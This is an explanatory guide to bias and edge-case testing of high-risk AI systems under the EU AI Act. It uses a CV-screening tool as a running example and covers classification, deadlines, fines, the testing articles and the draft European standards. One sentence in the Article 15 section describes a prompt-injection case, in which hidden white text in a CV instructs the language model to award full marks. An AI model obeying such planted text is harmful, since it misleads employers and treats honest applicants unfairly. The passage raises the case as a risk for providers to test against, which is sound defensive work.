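# Bias and edge-case testing for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

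## High-risk AI systems, who must test them and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans a few uses, leaves most systems largely alone, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its developer must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Bias testing compares how the system treats different groups of people, and edge-case testing looks for rare inputs on which it fails.

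### How a model learns, and the data that tests it

An employer might use a CV-screening tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100 and recommends those above a cut-off for interview. The software company that built the tool trained a model to produce the scores rather than writing rules for them. It used, say, 50,000 past applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its predictions are poor at first. After each batch of CVs, the training program compares the predictions with the recruiters' decisions and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the formula reproduces the recruiters' decisions fairly well. It also reproduces their habits, good and bad, and no engineer can identify those habits by reading the parameters.

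Many newer tools are built on a large language model that another company has trained on general text. The tool's developer only adapts the model or gives it written instructions. Because the developer never saw the training data, testing is the main way to find out what the model learnt from it.

The company splits the 50,000 applications into three sets. It might use 40,000 as the training set, from which the model learns its parameters. Another 5,000 form the validation set, which the developers use to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as how long to train. They keep the last 5,000, the test set, unused until the tool is finished, then use them to measure how well it works. Article 3 of the Act defines the three kinds of data similarly.

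The separation matters because a model can memorise its training examples and score very well on them. The validation set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developers try twenty versions on it and keep the best, part of that version's score is due to luck. Only data that wasn't used to train the model or choose between versions gives a fair estimate of how the tool will perform on new applicants.

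### Bias and edge cases

Bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people or how well it performs for them. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and the CV tool recommends 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The tool was not given the applicants' sex, but it was trained on the decisions of recruiters who seldom invited people with a gap in their employment, and more of the women have one. Testing can measure this difference, but whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question, with its own tests and defences.

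An edge case is a rare, extreme or unusually combined input or condition, within foreseeable use, where the system may fail. For example, an applicant may have worked part-time as both a nurse and a teacher for the same twelve years. A recruitment tool that adds up the years in each job would credit her with twenty-four years of experience, while one that treats overlapping dates as a typing error might credit her with none. If one CV in 500 has this kind of overlap, the tool could mishandle all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. If most people with such careers are women, the edge case is also a source of bias.

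"Within foreseeable use" depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use, context and conditions the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical file. Screening an unusual CV falls within the intended purpose of a CV-screening tool. An employer who runs the tool over existing staff to decide whom to dismiss is using it outside that purpose. The Act treats this as misuse, which is a different problem from an edge case.

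### The two routes into the high-risk class

A system's intended purpose also largely determines whether it is high-risk. Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to that classification, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the fullest official account of both.

The first route covers products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a check by an outside body before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and narrowed this route somewhat. An AI function that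 only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The same law removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The second route depends on what the system is for. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
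- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within these areas, only the listed uses count as high-risk until the Commission formally amends the list. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as one example. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft guidelines also give tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk examples.

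Providers of hiring tools often cite the human recruiter's final decision, but under the European Commission's draft the tool is still high-risk because its purpose is the same. Systems on the high-risk list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is close to the textbook case of profiling. A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for the exemption by itself, but if its output feeds a ranking program, the draft treats the two as one high-risk system.

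These guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and it published the draft on 19 May. It then took comments until 23 July, according to its web page for the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, reports a promise to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, which seems right, so a provider who departs from them would do well to record why.

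### Provider and deployer

The provider must test a high-risk AI system before release. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the running example, the software company is the provider and the employer that buys the tool is the deployer. The employer has duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the tool in use, but it does not have to repeat the provider's work. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own hiring is both provider and deployer. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also applies to companies outside Europe if they place AI on the EU market or if people use their AI's output in the EU.

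An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. The third is the most likely in practice. For example, a personnel department might instruct a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs and use it on real applicants. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's draft, that department may then have all of a provider's obligations, including testing.

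The amending law helps such a newcomer by requiring the chatbot's original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, in which case the employer has to test without this help. But if the original provider advertises the chatbot as fit for every office task, including hiring, a line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses will not keep it out of the high-risk class.

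### When the rules apply

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union changed that date a week beforehand.

| System | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

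The legislators postponed the dates because what providers needed in order to comply was late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Member states were also slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised compliance costs by more than the earlier date was worth.

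If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the date in the table, it may go on selling further units of that model with no new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A CV tool that reaches its first customer in November 2027 could therefore screen applicants for years without any of the tests that the Act requires of a tool launched five weeks later. Equality law and data protection law still bind the employer who uses it, but neither obliges the provider to produce the same evidence.

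A significant change to the design ends this grace period and triggers the full set of duties. The threshold for "significant" matters a great deal for software updated every few weeks. Recital 177 of the original Act equates "significant change" with "substantial modification", and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. However, whether a modification is substantial depends partly on whether the provider foresaw it in the first conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, and many older systems never had one. Replacing the language model underneath a CV tool looks like a significant change on any reading. Routine retraining on newer applications is harder to classify, and a provider who plans to retrain after December 2027 would be unwise to count on the grace period.

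Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", so a public employment service cannot keep an old, unaltered screening tool indefinitely. This date was already in the original Act, as the Commission's draft of May 2026 confirms, and it appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market. It is therefore doubtful that 2030 is a new, longer deadline or that it applies to public-sector systems in general, as Cooley suggests. The safer reading is that a tool first sold to a public authority in 2028 must comply from the start. Under a separate rule, AI components that were in place before August 2027 in the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and policing must comply by 31 December 2030.

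### Fines

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines, and member states write the detailed penalty rules within those limits. A provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, and €35 million or 7% for banned uses. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended that relief to "small mid-caps", except for banned uses. Orrick describes small mid-caps as companies that have outgrown the small and medium category but employ fewer than 750 people, with turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. A maker of CV software with 700 staff and a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million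 for failing to test its tool properly, while a competitor with the same turnover and 800 staff risks up to €15 million.

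## What the AI Act requires to be tested

No single article of the Act sets out a testing programme. A provider has to assemble one from Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 13 on instructions for the customer, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, Article 17 on quality management, and Annex IV on the contents of the technical documentation. Several of these provisions state that systems "shall be tested" or shall be accurate without naming who must ensure it. Article 16 makes the provider responsible.

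The AI Act's wording is general, so part of what lawyers and consultants present as a requirement is their interpretation. This applies to edge-case testing and, to a lesser extent, to bias testing. Both interpretations are well founded, but a provider who has to defend a test plan, or the absence of a test, needs to know which words in the Act support their position.

### Risks, thresholds and timing

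Article 9 is the only one of these provisions that directly requires testing, and it ties the tests to a risk analysis. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and any found through monitoring after release.

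AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the 2024 text in an online archive of AI laws, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare failure can still be a serious risk. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A plausible example is a recruiter using a tool made for office jobs to rank welders. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it probably excludes the risk that a prejudiced interviewer turns down someone the tool recommended.

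Paragraph 2 has a small drafting flaw. It requires measures only against the risks identified under its point (a), which covers intended use but not misuse, so on its own it would let a provider study foreseeable misuse and then do nothing about it. Paragraph 5 largely fixes this by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible, and to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

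Paragraph 6 gives testing three purposes: to find the most suitable measures against the risks, to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and to ensure that it meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. Testing serves the first purpose only if it happens early enough to influence the design, so a single round in the week before launch is too late. The Act does not define "consistently", but for a CV tool the natural meaning includes giving the same CV the same score twice and working about equally well across the kinds of job and applicant for which the provider sells it.

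Paragraph 8 requires testing during development "as appropriate" and, in any event, before release. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends, and a threshold is the value it must reach. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, which could mean provisional ones. The final wording leaves little doubt that the provider must choose the metrics and thresholds before it sees the results. A provider does not comply if it measures the CV tool's gap of 15 percentage points between men and women and only then decides that the gap is tolerable.

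The Act does not define "probabilistic" either. On the plainest reading, it means a limit on how often something may happen, since a trained model will always make some errors. An example would be "The tool misreads at most 2% of CVs with overlapping jobs." A stricter reading would also require the provider to state how certain the result is. One failure in 50 CVs and 100 failures in 5,000 both come to 2%, but the smaller test is much weaker evidence of the true rate. The Act does not require a confidence level, but a provider who sets none can pass a small test by luck.

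Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. It does not mention a separate test, but the general duty to test covers any such risk the provider identifies. For example, if employers use the CV tool to fill apprenticeships, some applicants will be 16 or 17 with very short CVs, and a model that learnt from adult careers may score them badly. Article 9 does not list the vulnerable groups, so a provider who decides that none needs attention should record the reasons.

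### Data, bias and systems without training

Article 10 requires the provider to manage the training, validation and test sets in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. Several of the practices it lists matter for testing.

One requirement is that providers state their assumptions about what the data measure. In the running example, the data record whom recruiters invited to interview, while the provider wants to know who was qualified. If recruiters overlooked qualified women, a model that copied their decisions exactly would get a perfect score on the test set. A provider who writes down "we treat invited applicants as qualified" may notice the problem before relying on that score.

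The provider must also examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. These duties cover more than unlawful discrimination, and they apply even if nobody has shown a bias to be unlawful. Article 4a allows the use of sensitive personal data for this work under strict conditions. The provider must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.

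Article 10(3) requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits that qualification and describes the data as "free of errors". According to the page, the summary has no legal force. No collection of 50,000 real CVs is free of errors, so the realistic evidence is a record of how the provider looked for errors and what it corrected.

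The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom customers will use the system. The provider may meet this requirement with one data set or a combination of several. For example, if the main test set contains only a dozen applicants over 60, the provider can add a second set of older applicants without changing the first. The provider can also add a set of rare CVs, even though that set would not be representative on its own.

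Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional conditions of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Results from German office workers' CVs are therefore poor evidence for a tool sold to Spanish hospitals.

All these sentences concern data sets, and none requires the provider to compare the finished system's outputs for different groups. Balanced data do not guarantee balanced outputs. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still penalise employment gaps, which more of the women have. The case for requiring output tests therefore rests mainly on Article 9 and Annex IV. Article 9 requires the provider to analyse risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, and to test the system to choose measures against those risks. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the system's accuracy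 for specific groups and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The provider cannot report these figures without measuring them, which strongly implies that it must test outputs for different groups.

Paragraph 6 covers systems developed without model training, such as a program that infers applicants' skills from a map of occupations that experts drew up by hand. For these systems, the data rules apply only to the test set, which must still be representative and which the provider must still check for bias. The map itself could be biased if the experts overlooked the skills people develop by running a household budget or caring for a relative.

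Article 10 does not settle which of its rules apply when a provider builds a tool on another company's language model and only writes instructions for it. The provider trains nothing itself, but the system clearly depends on a trained model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this situation with a bank's software developers and compliance staff in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of guiding questions for a recruitment system in which an outside model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up the shortlist. They argue that such a provider may struggle to obtain the technical information it needs to show compliance.

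Under Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, the provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the provider needs, and a breach can now lead to a fine. The rules cover the test set on either reading of Article 10, and the provider controls that set itself.

### Accuracy, faults and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

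To be robust, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* text. A CV tool might receive a scan with a page missing, or dates from a job board that has swapped the day and the month. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one remedy. For example, the tool could pass an unreadable CV to a person instead of scoring it zero, and the provider would then need to test that the handover works.

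Article 15 does not mention a robustness test report. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists one as evidence on its compliance page *Article 15*, along with a record of accuracy, error rates and limits. These reports would cover "difficult or imperfect conditions", which is a sensible reading of the duty. The institute also goes further than Article 16, which places the requirement on providers, by saying that deployers must comply too.

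Legal scholars have given this part of the Act little attention. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) addresses this gap by identifying legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions. The Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy but as much resilience as "possible", so testers have no clear stopping point, since they can always try another damaged CV.

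Article 15 covers deliberate attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the language model to award full marks. Testing for such attacks means searching for inputs that a hostile person would design, whereas edge cases arise without bad intent. Since the 2026 amendment, a system that comes under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but this does not apply to the accuracy and robustness requirements.

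Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the CV tool gives low scores to applicants with employment gaps. Employers then invite fewer of them, the provider retrains the model on those decisions, and the next version scores such applicants even lower. Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A tool that updates itself after every hiring decision clearly meets that description, but it is less clear whether a tool does if the provider sells a fixed version and retrains it once a year. Article 10 covers that case anyway, because its duty to examine data for bias applies "especially" where outputs influence future inputs. Neither article specifies what evidence the provider must produce, but a group-by-group comparison of successive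 versions would be the obvious choice.

### The basis for edge-case testing

The duty to test edge cases comes from several of the Act's testing provisions together, as the case of the part-time nurse and teacher shows. Neither those provisions nor the Act's definitions use the phrase "edge case".

Overlapping jobs are common enough for a provider to expect them, so a wrong score for an applicant who has held them is a foreseeable risk under Article 9. A tool that works well except on CVs with overlapping jobs is not performing consistently for its intended purpose. A test set with hardly any such CVs has a data gap under Article 10. Article 15 requires the tool to cope with inconsistencies in its environment, such as dates that seem to contradict each other. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes".

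No article of the AI Act explicitly requires a special test for rare inputs, but some targeted testing seems unavoidable. Suppose a provider tests its whole system on 5,000 CVs and meets its accuracy threshold. If one CV in 500 has overlapping jobs, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The overall figure therefore cannot show that the provider has dealt with a risk it should have foreseen.

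The same provisions limit the duty to risks that are reasonably foreseeable and that the provider can reasonably reduce, so the provider does not have to find every input on which the system fails. If it sells the tool for CVs in German and French, it has to test the tool on Finnish CVs only if customers can be expected to submit them anyway.

### No numerical limits

None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate, a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups. If a compliance guide gives a figure, such as a gap of no more than five percentage points, that figure is the guide's own advice, and a system's result against it does not prove either compliance with the Act or a breach.

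*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that "accuracy" has a broader meaning in the Act than in statistics. The Commission's request for European standards describes it as the system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it. At the time of the analysis, no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court decisions explained what level of accuracy is appropriate. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. Its draft of May 2026 covered only classification, but *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (Agence Europe, 2026) reported that guidelines on compliance would follow.

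Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that, until there is more guidance, the provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most. They give the example of an app for detecting skin cancer that claimed 99.8% accuracy, although the cancer is so rare that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well.

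The same problem arises in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a post and 100 of them are qualified.

| Result | Tool A | Tool B | A tool that rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 90 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Qualified share of those recommended | 50% | 83% | None recommended |

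Tool B has the highest accuracy, meaning the share of correct decisions, and Tool A is no more accurate than a tool that rejects everyone. Yet Tool B rejects half of the qualified applicants. An employer who wants to save interview time might prefer Tool B, while a qualified applicant would much rather face Tool A. The Act does not specify whose interest should determine the metric, although its emphasis on fundamental rights makes the applicants' interest hard to ignore.

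Combining the metrics raises a similar difficulty. Developers often merge the true positive rate (90% for Tool A, 50% for Tool B) and the share of recommended people who are qualified into a single number, the F1 score. It is about 0.64 for Tool A and 0.63 for Tool B, so two very different tools look almost the same. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, because a merged score makes it harder for an outsider to see which errors the provider chose to accept. Separate reporting seems right for the technical documentation, even if developers use a merged score internally.

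Third, the provider has to choose the test data. A test set can contain the right proportions of women and of black applicants and still include too few black women to measure how the tool treats them. The provider also has to decide how to estimate the uncertainty in its results. One common method, bootstrapping, draws many new samples from the test data and measures how much the score varies between them.

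Human recruiters are the obvious comparison for setting the threshold, but they differ, so the provider could take either the average recruiter or the best as its standard. A tool that only decides which CVs a recruiter reads first may be held to a lower standard than one that removes people from consideration. The provider must also decide whether every group has to meet the threshold, and whether the whole uncertainty range must lie above it or only the central estimate.

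The Act ties the "appropriate" level to the system's intended purpose, and Recital 74 adds the general state of the art. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. An authority could therefore reject a threshold as too low even if the system met it. Because there is no official figure, the authority would have to judge the provider's reasons for the threshold, so having none on file is risky.

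### Procedures, records and disclosure

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. Under point (d) of Article 17(1), the system must include test procedures for use before, during and after development, and specify how often each is carried out (European Commission, *Article 17*). This goes further than Article 9, whose explicit rule on the timing of tests covers only the period up to release. The system must also define the responsibilities of management and staff. Article 17 does not mention a test plan by name, but point (d) is the closest thing to a legal basis for one.

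A provider may scale the effort to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that compliance requires. A firm of twelve people can write much shorter procedures than a multinational, but it cannot accept a more biased tool. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17, including the part on test procedures, by following the governance rules in financial services law. They still need the risk management system under Article 9, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool has to test it.

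Annex IV determines what an inspector should find in the file. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Taken literally, "all" includes reports of failed tests. If the CV tool failed a bias test in March and passed in May after retraining, both reports belong in the file. The file should also include the provider's decisions about trade-offs between the requirements, such as whether to lower the cut-off score when doing so might narrow the gap between men and women but send more unqualified people to interview.

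Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics suit the system, but it does not explicitly require the same for thresholds. These enter the file indirectly, through the description of the risk management system and the general duty in Article 11 to demonstrate compliance. Because the date on a test report does not show when the provider chose the thresholds, a careful provider would record them in a separate document, signed and dated before the test begins.

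The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, on a template that the Commission must produce. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide to the technical documentation and another to quality management that includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

Some of the results must also reach the customer. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and the customer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. If testing shows that the CV tool misreads overlapping jobs and the provider has not fixed the problem, the provider must tell the employer about it in the instructions.

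The instructions for use have to include results for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV calls for accuracy by group without that qualifier, although everything it lists is required only "as applicable" to the system. An authority may therefore see figures that the employer never receives. For a CV tool, it is hard to see a good reason to leave them out, since equality law binds the employer and the figures would help it judge its legal position.

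The table separates the evidence that the text names from the evidence that a provider would reasonably need as well.

| Duty | Evidence named in the text | Evidence by inference | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2) and (9): analyse risks, misuse and effects on minors and vulnerable groups | A documented risk management system | A test for each relevant risk, and reasons for leaving out a group | Provider |
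| Article 9(6) and (8): test for consistent performance before release | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds, defined in advance | A signed and dated record of the thresholds, made before the test | Provider |
| Article 10(2) to (4): examine data for bias, gaps, representativeness and setting | Data management practices that cover each point | Written findings, and the number of people from each group in the test set | Provider, with information from any outside model supplier |
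| Article 10(6): apply the same rules to the test set of a system without model training | The same practices, for the test set only | The same findings, for the test set only | Provider |
| Article 15(1), (3) and (4): achieve appropriate accuracy and resilience to faults | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Reports on robustness and edge-case tests | Provider |
| Article 15(4): control feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | Mitigation measures | A comparison of successive versions by group | Provider |
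| Article 13: inform the customer | Expected accuracy, circumstances that affect it and, when appropriate, results by group | Reasons for omitting results by group | Provider, who writes the instructions; deployer, who must follow them |
| Article 17(1)(d) and (m): organise the testing | Written test procedures, their frequency and staff responsibilities | A test plan for each system | Provider, including its management |
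| Annex IV: document the testing | Test logs, all signed and dated reports, metrics for discriminatory impacts, accuracy by group | Reports of failed tests, and reasons for each threshold | Provider, whose responsible staff sign the reports |

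## What the European standards add

The AI Act leaves the choice of measures and limits to the provider. European standards are supposed to narrow that choice, or at least set a fixed procedure for making it. A standard is a technical document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed method. By early December 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had legal effect under the Act. The standards on bias, data and accuracy, which matter more to testers, were still drafts.

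### How a standard becomes harmonised

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including some outside the EU. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025.

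The committee's working groups write the text. National members vote and comment on it in a public enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members then take a formal vote. Next the European Commission assesses whether the text satisfies the Act and the request. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The Commission described its part in this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

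The quality management draft, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026, falling short on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee revised the text, and the standard reached the Official Journal in October.

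### What the presumption gives

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to show that its system meets the requirements without the help of this presumption.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, according to the European Commission's 2025 request. A provider who follows a standard on datasets must therefore still show that the CV tool can handle damaged scans. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so if a rejected applicant sues the employer for discrimination, the court will apply equality law, whatever standard the software company followed.

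A draft standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging, is marked "subject to change without notice" on its cover. A vendor who advertises a tool as "compliant with prEN 18283" is describing only the method the tool uses.

### Where each standard stands

| Standard | Subject | Duty it serves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
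| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft; public enquiry ran until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10 | Draft; public enquiry opened in October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft; the committee had aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
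| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Draft; public enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Article 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Article 15, accuracy | Draft |

The prEN 18229 series is the easiest to cite incorrectly. In February 2026 it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided it further. Part 1 now covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions accuracy but not robustness in its summary of Part 4, so robustness presumably has its own part. Guides written before the change, and some written after it, still cite "Part 2" for both accuracy and robustness.

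prEN 18281 would matter to the running example only if the tool also analysed video interviews. For software that reads CVs, a document on evaluating natural language processing systems, ISO/IEC 23282, is closer to the task. It explains how to select, carry out and interpret such evaluations, and ETUC's newsletter lists it as approved with comments.

CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards came too late. The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around October 2027, about two months before the rules apply to CV-screening tools. That is too late for a provider to start collecting test data, so it has good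 reason to work from the draft now and record which version it used.

### EN 18286 and the organisation of testing

The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a CV tool that satisfies an employer by halving the time spent on hiring still has poor quality if it unlawfully shuts out older applicants.

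The draft has clauses on verification, data management, changes to a system and monitoring after release. It also lists activities that can help verify how well a provider has controlled risks to fundamental rights, including consultation with the people affected or organisations that represent them, testing under real-world conditions, and review by independent experts from several fields. A test on past applications can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, so the provider of the CV tool might ask a disability organisation which features of its members' careers the software is likely to misread.

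Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It won't give them the presumption of conformity, because JTC 21 does not intend that standard to be harmonised under the Act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards and certification company BSI, explain that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs its use of AI, while EN 18286 concerns whether each of its AI systems complies with the Act. They find that the two standards overlap heavily on management and match least on controls for individual systems, which include testing. The distinction is sound, although BSI sells certification and so has a commercial interest in EN 18286.

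EN 18286 is not a risk management system, as Naderi and colleagues note, and it does not replace the assessment of the product. A provider could follow every clause and still not have an official limit on the gap between men and women. The Commission's request also describes the presumption in terms of Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. A provider should therefore treat EN 18286 as good evidence of a sound organisation and make the case for the CV tool's performance separately.

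### prEN 18283 and the bias profile

prEN 18283 is the draft that comes closest to saying how to test for bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias that arises from design choices in the algorithm, according to the abstract in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft. The most detailed public account of its requirements is a critical commentary by Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*.

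The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These are sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or any other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age and sexual orientation. The list is longer than the one in EU employment equality law, which does not cover social origin or property, for example. A CV tool can infer both from a home address or school name, so a provider that checked only sex and age would have to explain why it left out the other grounds.

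For each risk, the provider then chooses a measure of bias and justifies the choice. Before any testing, the provider also sets a tolerance, which is the largest difference or failure rate it will accept. All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

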